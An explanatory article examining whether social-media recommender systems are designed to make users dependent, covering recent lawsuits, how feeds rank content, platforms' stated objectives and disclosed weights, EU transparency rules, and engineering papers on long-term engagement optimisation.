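# Are recommender systems designed to make users dependent? Stated objectives, internal documents and the evidence

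## What the claim says and how a recommender ranks content

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user based on predictions about that user. Unlike a search engine, it doesn't need a query. TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook show a feed as soon as someone opens them. The technique dates back to the 1990s, when engineers began suggesting items to people based on what others with similar tastes had liked. Music services, news sites and online shops now use it too.

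Critics accuse the companies behind the largest feeds of building them to make people dependent, and the companies deny it. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states. The states had accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta rejected that charge when the trial opened a week earlier (Reuters, 2026, *Meta rejects claims it sought to hook children to Facebook, Instagram*). In March a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube liable in a similar case brought by one young woman. Meta had appealed by July (AP, 2026).

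The accusation contains a claim about cause (these systems make people dependent) and a claim about intent (their makers mean them to). Either can be true without the other. A company could try to make its users dependent and fail, or it could make them dependent without intending to.

### Three meanings of "designed"

"Designed to foster dependency" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides of the dispute slide between them.

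In its strongest sense, the claim is that people at the company deliberately build the system to make users dependent, because users who struggle to stop keep coming back. Proof would mostly have to come from inside the company, such as a plan to increase compulsive use or a decision that makes sense only if somebody wanted it. If a team had two versions of a feed that earned the same money and chose the one that more users complained they could not put down, that choice would be hard to explain any other way. A goal of raising time spent is much weaker evidence, since a company that only wanted people to like its product would probably want time spent to rise too.

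On a weaker meaning, the company accepts dependency as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as advertising revenue. It learns that some users become dependent and carries on. The relevant evidence shows who knew what and when, such as dated internal research, a record that the people in charge saw it, or a remedy they rejected because usage would fall. The company could reasonably reply that the research found only a weak correlation that looks conclusive in hindsight, that managers acted on the research, or that the remedy didn't work when they tried it.

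Dependency could also be an unforeseen side effect. This would require that the effect exists and that nobody at the company had measured it or received a credible warning. Once a company's own researchers have found the effect and told their managers, the company can no longer use this defence, and carrying on unchanged starts to look like acceptance of the effect.

Design intent covers effects the makers aimed at and effects they knowingly accepted, but not those they failed to foresee. An experiment in which a feed leads people to use an app more than they want to would support the causal claim, but it wouldn't establish which of these three kinds of effect the overuse was. A damning memo can show what somebody wanted without showing that they achieved it.

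*Engineered Addiction* (Kuntz, 2026), an article in the trade magazine *Psychiatric Times*, quotes two versions of the charge from the Los Angeles litigation. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, had "engineered addiction in children's brains", which implies that addiction was the aim. The written complaint alleges "design features aimed at maximizing youth engagement to drive advertising revenue". That phrase alone alleges only that the companies aimed for engagement and revenue. To show that they intended dependency, one also has to show that they knew what maximising engagement would do to children.

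### How a feed gets its order

Companies publish little about how they run their recommenders day to day. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fuller accounts. Its authors, who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, drew partly on their own experience. The paper presents a simplified design that no single platform follows exactly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and former industry staff, describes much the same sequence of steps.

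A purpose can enter this sequence in four places: the training target, the score weights, the launch metric and the team goal.

A recommender starts with a pool of items, from which moderators and their software remove whatever breaks the platform's rules. The pool may still hold billions of items, too many to examine closely for each person who opens the app. A fast filter that needs little computation therefore gathers candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand items that might suit the user at that moment. Engineers tune the filter to let in too many items rather than too few, because a slower, more careful step comes next.

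In that step, statistical models predict what the user would do with each candidate. One model might estimate the chance of a like, another the chance of a comment, and another the number of minutes the person would watch. The inputs, called signals, describe the item, the user's past activity and the context, such as the time of day. Engineers train each model on records of past behaviour and choose what it should learn to predict, which is called the training target. The target could be minutes watched, which makes the model good at finding videos that hold people, or survey answers, which make it good at finding videos that people say they valued.

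Platforms do survey their users. Stray and colleagues mention that Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time" and that YouTube asks people to rate earlier recommendations. But only a small fraction of users ever see a survey, while everyone who scrolls produces behavioural data, so platforms have many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers. They usually make up for the shortage by training a model on the available answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. Those predictions can then be used in the ranking alongside predicted clicks and minutes, but they can be wrong and have to be checked regularly against real answers.

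Next, the system combines the predictions into one score per item. In the simplest version, it multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights determine how many minutes of watching count as much as one like. Some systems use a neural network to produce the score instead. Moehring and colleagues explain that engineers then assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns to predict that value for new items. In these systems, the weighting happens in the data used to train the network.

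The highest-scoring items then go through a final adjustment called re-ranking, which might stop five videos on the same subject from appearing in a row. This may be for the user's benefit, but Moehring and colleagues point out that there can also be a commercial reason, since a monotonous feed might hold people's attention better today but tire them in the long run.

Recommender systems also change over time as engineers propose and test new signals, models or weights. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the current version or the new one and compare the two groups. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. The metric used to decide whether to release the new version to everyone is called the launch metric. Usually there are several, and a change improves some while worsening others. Stray and colleagues write that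 if a change makes the feed more varied but lowers engagement, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. Teams also set guardrails, which limit how far a later change may lower a protected metric.

Most such tests are too short to show much about dependency, which may take months to develop. A better method is a holdout, in which the company withholds a change from a randomly chosen group of users for a long time to measure its lasting effect. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require companies to run holdouts for at least twelve months and publish the results.

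The team goal, which sits a level above the individual launch, is the business target by which managers judge the people who build the feed. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. A team that needs its usage figure to rise by the end of the quarter will tend to propose changes that raise it, even if nobody has told it to make users dependent.

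Engagement is measured user activity, such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting and returning, and it can serve in all four places. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. That correlation is the only justification for using engagement, and it is imperfect. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a worse proxy for what it stood for once people base decisions on it.

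### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a platform ranks videos by this formula:

Score = 0.5 × expected minutes watched + 2 × chance of a like

Suppose the models predict that a user will watch video A for four minutes, with a 2% chance of a like, and video B for one minute, with a 30% chance of a like. A scores 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0.02 = 2.04 and B scores 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.10, so A ranks first. The platform then adds a third term, 3 × the predicted chance that the user would call the video worthwhile if asked. If that chance is 20% for A and 90% for B, A's score rises to 2.04 + 3 × 0.20 = 2.64 and B's to 1.10 + 3 × 0.90 = 3.80, so B ranks first.

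| | Expected minutes | Chance of a like | Chance of "worthwhile" | Original score | Score with survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 4 | 2% | 20% | 2.04 | 2.64 |
| Video B | 1 | 30% | 90% | 1.10 | 3.80 |

B now wins comfortably, and the only change is the weight on the survey question, which rose from 0 to 3. Any weight above about 1.34 would have put B ahead, because B trails by 0.94 points on the original formula and leads by 70 percentage points on the survey question (0.94 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.34).

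Whether the team keeps the new formula depends on the launch metric. Suppose the team tests the formula on a random group of users, and expected watching in this one slot falls from four minutes to one. If the launch metric is total minutes over the next fortnight, and the same thing happens across the feed, the test looks like a failure and the team drops the survey term. If the metric is the share of users who still come back two months later, the formula might pass. A team that tries dozens of weights and keeps whichever ones raise the launch metric will end up with weights that favor that metric, even if nobody decided that minutes matter more than whether users find what they watch worthwhile.

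The formula has no term for dependency. Four expected minutes add the same two points to the score whether they come from someone absorbed in a documentary or from someone who meant to be asleep an hour ago. Even if the company published every weight, a heavy one on minutes would show what it was willing to give up for them, but not that anyone wanted users who cannot stop. A survey term would not prove good intentions either, since a company might add one because satisfied users stay for years. Systems trained for long-term reward leave the same ambiguity, because a person may keep returning out of satisfaction or compulsion.

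### Heavy use, habit, dependency and addiction

The word "addiction" covers several conditions in this debate, and evidence for one of them often does duty as evidence for another.

Heavy use, meaning a large amount of use, is the easiest thing to measure and probably the least informative. According to *When time slows down* (2025), a paper on distorted time perception and addictive use, the objective amount of time spent on social networks is not by itself a reliable indicator of addiction. Speakers at a 2024 meeting of the American Psychiatric Association similarly defined problematic use by the problems a person experiences, not by frequency. Velez, Rached and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Use in Youth*, a resource document for psychiatrists, cite a meta-analysis in which young people whose use was intense but not problematic reported more support from friends than less active users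 did. Those with problematic use reported lower satisfaction with life and school and less support from their families. A study that combined the two groups as "heavy users" would obscure both findings.

A habit is use that a cue triggers automatically, as when someone steps into a lift and takes out their phone without thinking. Habits can be useful or harmless, and *Media mastery and digital devices* (2026), a study of students' experiences of being connected, treats automatic media use as possible without dependency or addiction. A company's statement that it wants its app to become a daily habit therefore suggests that it wants people to use the app without stopping to think, but doesn't necessarily mean that it wants them to be addicted.

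A person has a self-control problem when they use a service more than they planned or wished to, such as spending sixty minutes on it after meaning to spend twenty. Researchers can measure this by asking people in advance how much they plan to use the service and then logging how much they do. The problem comes in degrees, and a person may exceed their plan every evening without minding much.

Dependency is use that a person would, on reflection, prefer to reduce but finds hard to reduce. Someone who wants to cut down and does so the following week is not dependent, and neither is someone who would find stopping hard but has no wish to stop. Because this definition relies on the user's own judgment, it avoids treating every absorbing pastime as a disease. But it can miss people who are plainly worse off and don't mind, such as a teenager who loses two hours of sleep a night and thinks the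 trade is fair.

Clinical addiction is a narrower concept. Velez and colleagues define problematic social media use, the term many researchers now prefer, as a persistent pattern of excessive or compulsive engagement. Its signs are impaired control, preoccupation, tolerance (needing more over time), withdrawal, and significant interference with daily life. They add that researchers in the field have not agreed on concepts or terms.

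Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises "social media addiction" as a disorder. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, contains one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder, and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, according to the *Psychiatric News* special report *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?* (2024). The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gaming disorder as well as gambling disorder. Marc Potenza, an addiction psychiatrist at Yale, told Kuntz that problematic social media use could potentially fall under the ICD-11 category "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors". Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told her that social media addiction may well turn out to be a genuine disorder, though perhaps one that affects only a small group. Estimates of how many people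 have it vary considerably with the definition.

The lack of a diagnosis matters less than either side tends to suggest. People may still be dependent, because diagnostic manuals change slowly and dependency covers more than they would list. But a lawyer or legislator who calls a feed addictive is not reporting a medical finding.

Users' descriptions of themselves as addicted need similar care. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* (2026), several students called themselves addicted, one because she worried constantly about keeping her phone charged. The researchers had not assessed the students clinically and warned against reading the word as a diagnosis. Kuntz also cites research by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood in which social media users overestimated how addicted they were, and those who thought themselves more addicted felt less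 able to control their use. If the label itself weakens people's sense of control, some of the loss of control that users report in surveys may come from the public argument about addiction rather than from the apps.

### The recommender and the features around it

The recommender selects the content a user sees next, while other app features control how that content is delivered and prompt the user to look. Infinite scroll loads new posts automatically, so the user never reaches the bottom of a page. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Push notifications alert the user while the app is closed. Apps may also display like counts, or streaks that record how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages.

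Much of the public case against the platforms concerns this whole bundle. In October 2026 a Los Angeles court began selecting a jury for another trial, this one against Meta and Snap, and the plaintiffs' complaint names endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. According to Ortutay, the changes Meta accepted in its settlement with the states include a hard cap on children's daily time, enforced pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on like counts. Most of these change the features around the feed and leave its ranking as it was.

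Research has the same difficulty. Stray and colleagues note that most studies of social media and well-being were not designed to separate algorithmic selection from everything else people do on these services. They cite experimental signs that social media use involves habit formation and self-control problems, but add that personalised recommendation may not be responsible, because researchers have found the same kind of addiction to broadcast television, which shows everyone the same thing. Moehring and colleagues likewise find too little research on which elements of a platform's design harm children.

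The boundary between the two lists is also blurry. A single platform runs many recommenders, and Moehring and colleagues count notifications and autoplay selections as things recommenders control. An alert is a feature, but choosing which events to send alerts about may be a ranking problem much like ranking the feed.

The parts can also strengthen each other, in which case there may be no single correct answer to how much of the effect comes from the recommender. In another invented case, people spend 30 minutes a day on an app that shows posts in order of time and splits them into pages. Endless scrolling alone raises this to 35 minutes, personalised ranking alone raises it to 40, and the two together raise it to 60. Ranking therefore adds 10 minutes in an app with pages and 25 in an app without them. Someone who compared only the plainest version with the full one would find 30 extra minutes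 but couldn't tell how much to attribute to ranking. To isolate the recommender, an experimenter has to change which posts people see, or their order, and leave the scrolling, autoplay and alerts unchanged.

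## What platforms say they optimise

YouTube says its recommender is meant to satisfy viewers. Facebook talks about value, TikTok about joy, Netflix about long-term satisfaction, and X's owner, Elon Musk, about time that users don't regret. Such statements are easy to make, but over the years the companies have published enough about their predictions, surveys and weights for outsiders to compare some of the statements with how the systems work.

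### YouTube: clicks, minutes, stars

Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommender, described its history in a YouTube blog post in September 2021. The early system mostly showed everyone the same popular videos. Later it treated a click as a sign of interest, until the team learned in 2011 that people often click on a video and then don't watch it. In 2012 they added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Goodrow presents the fall as a loss YouTube accepted to give viewers more value, but watch time is also a measure of engagement.

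Watch time can also include videos that viewers later regret. Goodrow describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and writes that YouTube doesn't want viewers "regretting the videos they spend time watching". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the missing ratings, and the team tests it against survey answers left out of its training data. In Arab News, Goodrow and his colleague Jim McFadden explained that an earlier use of survey data was meant to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired programmes.

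A YouTube spokeswoman quoted in Fortune (2019) said the company began focusing on satisfaction in 2016. The same article describes two newer internal metrics, one of which tracked total time on the site, and reports that they influenced much more than recommendations. YouTube was therefore still measuring time spent for some purposes three years after the change.

The most recent statement is on YouTube's help page for creators. As of February 2026, YouTube said there that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". On the same page, it advises creators to post steadily so that their audience comes to treat the channel as "a routine they anticipate". This is close to recommending habit formation, although a routine people look forward to isn't necessarily a dependency.

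YouTube sometimes overrides viewer satisfaction. Goodrow concedes that some people would report being very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube demotes those videos anyway. He told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction is what matters most "after responsibility". In his blog post, he describes no similar rule for a viewer who enjoys every video but has been watching for hours.

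### Facebook: "meaningful" and "worth your time"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Later that month Facebook told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. Few public statements by a platform are this specific about both a team's goal and its expected effect on use.

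Surveys followed in 2019. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) explains that when people call a post worth their time, the company tries to show similar posts higher in the feed. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) describes a single score for each post, optimised for "our primary objective of long-term value", and says Facebook learns what has long-term value by asking people.

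An undated page on Meta's transparency site gives more detail about posts from friends, groups and Pages. More than 100 models make predictions about each user, and Meta groups the main predictions by how well they indicate that a post is valuable. The group it uses most includes the chance that someone will "meaningfully interact" with a post, which Meta defines as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing "and/or spending time viewing it". Under that definition, viewing a post for long enough may count as a meaningful interaction. The same group also includes predicted viewing time. The next group includes the chance that someone will find a post worth their time and the chance that they will reply to an event invitation.

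Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated on 24 June 2026, is the current document on how Facebook ranks posts from strangers. In it, Meta promises to rank posts higher if they "will provide more value for you", and lists the significant predictions it uses. These include how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or dismiss it. None of these predictions comes from a survey. The list is incomplete, so Meta may also use a survey model, but a reader would conclude that value here mostly means predicted behaviour.

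### TikTok and Netflix

TikTok says it wants to provide "inspiring, enriching and joyful" experiences. In its account of the For You feed, as it stood in June 2024, TikTok describes each video's score as "an estimate of how likely you are to interact" with it. The score draws on predictions of whether the user will like, share, finish or skip the video, or watch it for a certain time. A few paragraphs later, TikTok describes the same score as "the likelihood you'll enjoy the video". Between the two descriptions, it doesn't explain why interaction would indicate enjoyment, and it mentions no survey that could test whether it does.

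TikTok apparently describes what it optimises in more varied terms internally than in public. A leaked document named four goals, including "long-term user value" and "platform value", according to Fortune (2025). TikTok's public description of its recommender may also no longer apply to the American app. Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that in January ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, agreed to license its algorithm to a new US company owned mainly by American investors.

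Netflix's engineers wrote in 2024 that their recommendations aim for "long-term member satisfaction", and that satisfied members are more likely to keep subscribing. Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions, so extra viewing matters mainly if it helps to keep a customer. The company therefore has less reason than an advertising business to increase viewing for its own sake, though it has just as much reason to want customers back the next month.

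### X's "unregretted user-seconds" and its published code

Musk has said that X's goal is "to maximize unregretted user-seconds". In a post reproduced in Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*, he complained that the feed was pushing too much negativity, which "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". He restated the goal in January 2026 while promising to publish the full algorithm within a week, according to The Free Press Journal's *Tesla & SpaceX CEO Elon Musk To Open X Algorithm To Public*.

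If X really pursued this objective, it would have a reason not to make users dependent, since dependent users presumably regret much of the time they spend there. X has published an unusual amount of its ranking code, so outsiders can check whether that code takes regret into account.

Twitter, now X, first released its recommendation code in March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan judged that the most important disclosure was the weights on different kinds of engagement. Engineers adjust the weights too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter had to publish them separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) quotes some of these weights: one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the author of the post answered it. Narayanan was pleased to find no prediction of whether users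 would pause on a post while scrolling (dwelling), because he thought that ranking on this would spread trashy content that people can't help staring at.

X's next releases were less informative about weights. Bekavac and Mayer took the 2025 version, a repository of roughly 615,000 lines, and traced each ranking decision backwards from the finished timeline. They found 13 places where the running code depends on something X had not published, including the real values of 30 ranking weights, which the public code sets to 0.0. Outsiders could therefore see which actions X predicts but not how it weights them. X left the weights out again in January 2026, "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. When the programmer Björn Roberg tried the May version, it did not compile because more than sixty named settings were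 missing (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*).

On 13 August 2026, X published working weights. The Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026) put one of them in a headline, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

The documentation that X (2026) released in May gives the formula:

Final score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

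This is the same kind of weighted sum that ranked videos A and B in the worked example, but with fifteen predicted actions instead of three. Eleven are forms of engagement, such as liking, replying, sharing and watching a video, now including dwelling. The other four are signs of displeasure: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. None of the fifteen represents regret or satisfaction.

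A defender of X could answer that the signs of displeasure do that job, and the weights partly support this. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release, puts a like at 0.708 points and a "not interested" at −55.72 in December 2026 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). By his reading, the penalty was −43.2 in August, and X has increased it four times since. Because the formula multiplies each weight by a probability, a 0.1% chance of "not interested" lowers a post's score by about 0.056 points, enough to cancel a 7.9% chance of a like. So X does give up some engagement to avoid showing people posts they would reject. But "not interested" applies to a single post, so someone who finds every post interesting but regrets the whole hour has no reason to press it.

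Even with complete weights, researchers still need the production models and the data that trained them, and Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. The ranking formula also doesn't show how X decides which changes to keep. X might survey users about regret and reject every change that increases it. "Unregretted user-seconds" would then be a metric for deciding what to launch, and it wouldn't appear in the score. The code is also compatible with Musk just liking the phrase and X not using it as a metric.

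### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and explain any options users have for changing these parameters. Under Article 38, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling.

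Whatever document a company uses to comply, its public explanations show roughly how much a user can learn.

| Account | Predicted actions | Weights | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, February 2026 | Some signals, no list of predictions | None | Among the signals |
| Meta, posts from friends, groups and Pages, undated | Long list | Rough grouping by usefulness | "Worth your time", second group |
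| Meta, recommended posts, June 2026 | Partial list | None | None listed |
| TikTok, June 2024 | Partial list | None | None listed |
| X, May 2026 | Fifteen actions | Published in August 2026 | None listed |

The lists provide some useful information. For example, they show that Facebook and TikTok both predict how long a person will look at something, which is not clear from either company's slogan. Some of the detail, though, is nearly unreadable. One signal that Meta lists for predicted viewing time is "How long have you been seen the triggered post". Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the companion document for posts from friends, explains that a lightweight model first picks about 500 posts. It lists many signals for ranking them but does not give their weights.

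That omission can hide what a feed favours. In the worked example, videos A and B changed places once the weight on the survey question passed 1.34. A disclosure that named all three predictions would have been accurate above or below that weight, so a reader couldn't have told from it whether the feed favoured minutes or worthwhile videos. Article 27 requires companies to explain relative importance, but they can do so with a sentence or a rough grouping instead of numbers. The article also concerns the parameters of the ranking, so a company can comply without revealing its launch metrics, team goals or test results.

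Companies usually defend withholding details of their ranking by saying that openness helps people game the feed. Meta said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it could safely disclose only so much about the signals it uses against harmful content. This argument is reasonable for spam filters but less convincing for the weight on watch time. X weakened it further by publishing in August the kind of information it had withheld on security grounds in January. Narayanan argues that transparency must cover how a company configures its ranking, including how it defines engagement, and that disclosing this doesn't require releasing any code. He also thinks that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

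Bekavac and Mayer note that under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of dead ends to decide what to request.

### What happens to a survey answer

Even if a company asks people what they value and uses the answers, it must still turn them into a ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows how much can change in that process.

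Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale of one to five, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. It reduces each answer to a yes or no, then trains a small model to predict the result for everyone else. Much of that model's input comes from the main ranking system's existing predictions about behaviour, so it learns which patterns of expected engagement tend to go with a yes.

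Meta's survey model identifies a person's interests with a precision of 63.2%, up from 48.3% for the rules of thumb it replaced. By the viewers' own account, more than half of the videos the old rules picked as matches were wrong, and more than a third of the new model's picks still are. In the ranking, Meta gives videos with a high predicted match a "modest boost" and moves those with a low one down. In a test on more than 10 million users, this change raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, and cut low ratings by 6.84%. Meta also reports better retention in a measure it labels "tier 0", which presumably means one of its most important.

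All of this could fairly be called optimising for satisfaction. But the survey answers are the training target of only one small model, that model has a modest influence on the score, and the results Meta highlights include engagement and retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement on a social media platform, where a model based on survey answers adjusts the final ranking and the reported gains are again in engagement and retention. A more revealing test would be what Meta or the other platform did if ratings went up and retention went down, which neither result shows.

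Meta asks users whether a video matches their interests, and YouTube asks them to rate a video with stars. Both questions are about a single video, while a self-control problem concerns total viewing time. Suppose someone plans to watch for twenty minutes but watches forty two-minute videos, each of which deserves five stars. All eighty minutes count as valued watch time, even though the person watched for an hour longer than planned. A recommender trained on such ratings might well show fewer poor videos, but it could also get better at finding videos that make stopping harder. To detect that, a company would have to ask people about the whole session, preferably the next morning.

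### Do people use more of what they value?

The companies' main argument is that worry about metrics is misplaced because people return to services they value, as they do to restaurants they like. They say a feed that leaves its users feeling cheated will lose them, so a company that looks far enough ahead will find that making its feed more valuable to users also makes them use it more.

There is evidence that platforms can gain without serving low-quality content. Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. The Reels test also raised both ratings and engagement.

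But how much people use a platform often doesn't match how much they value it, as the companies themselves concede. Musk's remark about negativity and Goodrow's late night are both examples. Meta writes that models trained only on engagement tend to recommend videos that score well on watch time in the short run but don't reflect what people truly care about. Participants in research by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want YouTube to recommend again. Some TikTok users complain that unwanted videos keep coming even after they press "not interested", according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026).

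Optimising over a longer period should weed out videos that people click on and then resent, because resentful users eventually leave. It does much less for people who resent their use but stay, who are the people the accusation of designed dependence concerns. Formal models describe this limit more precisely.

A stated objective is therefore weak evidence of design intent. Saying that it optimises for "long-term satisfaction" doesn't clear a company, because that goal may carry little weight in the ranking. Such statements are better evidence of what a company knew. By 2021 at the latest, YouTube was saying publicly that people regret some of the time they spend watching, so it could hardly claim later to have been unaware of this. But regretting a video is far short of dependency, and YouTube's knowledge of regret doesn't prove that it knew about dependency.

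Companies could defend themselves most persuasively by showing that they kept changes that made users happier but reduced usage. Zuckerberg promised something like this in his 2018 announcement. Most of the successes published since then have increased both happiness and usage, and companies choose which successes to publish. They could make their case much stronger by releasing the results of the changes they rejected, showing the effects on both survey answers and time spent.

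## Engineering papers on long-term engagement

Engineers at YouTube, JD.com, Kuaishou and Spotify have built recommenders that use long-horizon optimisation and published papers about them. This technique chooses recommendations for their effect on behaviour over days or months, beyond the next click. If the companies are right that a feed has to satisfy people to keep them, optimising over a longer period should make a recommender better for its users. The papers are better evidence of a company's aims than its slogans are, because the engineers had to write the aim down as a formula.

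### Reward, return and discount factor

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions lead to the most total reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2018) defines its main parts. The state is what the system knows about the user at a given moment, such as recent viewing and the time of day. The action is what it recommends. The reward is a number that engineers attach to the user's response, such as minutes watched. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After each recommendation the user reacts, the state changes, and the system chooses again.

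An ordinary ranking model picks whatever has the highest expected reward right now. In reinforcement learning the target is the discounted return, which adds up present and future rewards but counts later ones less:

Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the present reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The system's time horizon is roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps, or about ten steps when γ is 0.9. A step might be one video, one visit or one day, so the same discount factor can cover a few minutes or several weeks.

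An invented example shows why the horizon matters. Policy X fills the feed with cliffhangers. People watch for 60 minutes today, then tire of it and watch for 40 minutes on every later day. Policy Y gets 50 minutes every day. If a step is one day and the reward is minutes watched, the returns are:

X = 60 + 40γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Y = 50 ÷ (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that X wins only if 60 − 20γ is greater than 50, so the discount factor γ must be below 0.5.

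| Daily discount factor | Return of X | Return of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.1 | 71.4 | X |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 420 | 500 | Y |

A longer horizon therefore favours restraint in this case, which is the kind the companies have in mind. But the result depends on the numbers. Suppose policy Z gets only 45 minutes today but 55 on every later day, because people gradually find the app harder to put down. By the same arithmetic, Z beats Y whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

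The reward also doesn't measure why people watch for Y's 50 minutes. One user might plan to watch for 50 minutes and enjoy them, while another might plan on 20, watch for 50, and have deleted and reinstalled the app twice this month. Both are recorded as watching 50 minutes a day, so both produce the same return. A longer horizon adds more days of watch time to the sum, but no information about whether the person wanted to spend that time watching.

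### Which recommendation brought someone back?

Looking further ahead also makes learning much harder. Suppose someone watches 200 short videos on Monday and opens the app an hour earlier than usual on Tuesday. The cause may be one of the videos, the mix of all 200, or something unrelated, such as a delayed train. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) write in *PrefRec* that if a user starts visiting more often, nobody can know exactly which recommendation led to it. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem.

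Maystre, Russo and Zhao, who worked on Spotify's podcast recommendations, describe two more complications in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023). Recommending a podcast for the first time may be worthwhile only if the app recommends it again later, so the value of one decision depends on later ones. Separate teams also run the home page, the search page and the playlists, and each tunes its own part for immediate results.

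Noise also makes long-term effects hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring the effect of one recommendation on months of listening to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one recommendation adds a minute of listening over 60 days, while total listening varies between users with a standard deviation of 1,000 minutes. By the usual rule of thumb, an experimenter would need about 16 million users in each group to reliably detect the effect of that one recommendation.

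Big changes in behaviour are also rare and slow. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google followed 2 million people who seldom visited a very large, unnamed platform. After five months, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors. In a sample covering a longer period, people who became frequent visitors took 15 weeks on average to do so.

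Because of these difficulties, many firms rely on short-term data. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, note that practitioners often use short experiments even for changes they intend to keep. Maystre and colleagues write that companies almost always train their algorithms on short-term metrics. Long-horizon systems were therefore probably not typical of the industry, at least in 2023.

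### YouTube looks a few hours ahead, then a few days

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first of YouTube's two well-known systems, a model that gathers candidate videos for the home page and for the panel beside the video player. The stated aim is to maximise "each user's long term satisfaction with the system", but the reward is based on user activity and added up over only 4 to 10 hours. A recommended video that the viewer doesn't click earns nothing. The system could learn that a video leads to a long evening of watching, but not what happens to the viewer over the following month.

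REINFORCE, the learning rule, makes a recommendation more likely if high total rewards followed it in the past. The training records come from older recommenders, so a video they showed often will have collected plenty of reward just because many people saw it. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record by the chance that the new recommender would show the video, divided by the chance that the old ones did. If those chances are 10% and 2%, the record counts five times. They tested the correction in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old recommender favoured the worst items. By their formula, a model without the correction would end up choosing the best item less than 5% of the time, whereas the corrected model learned to choose it every time.

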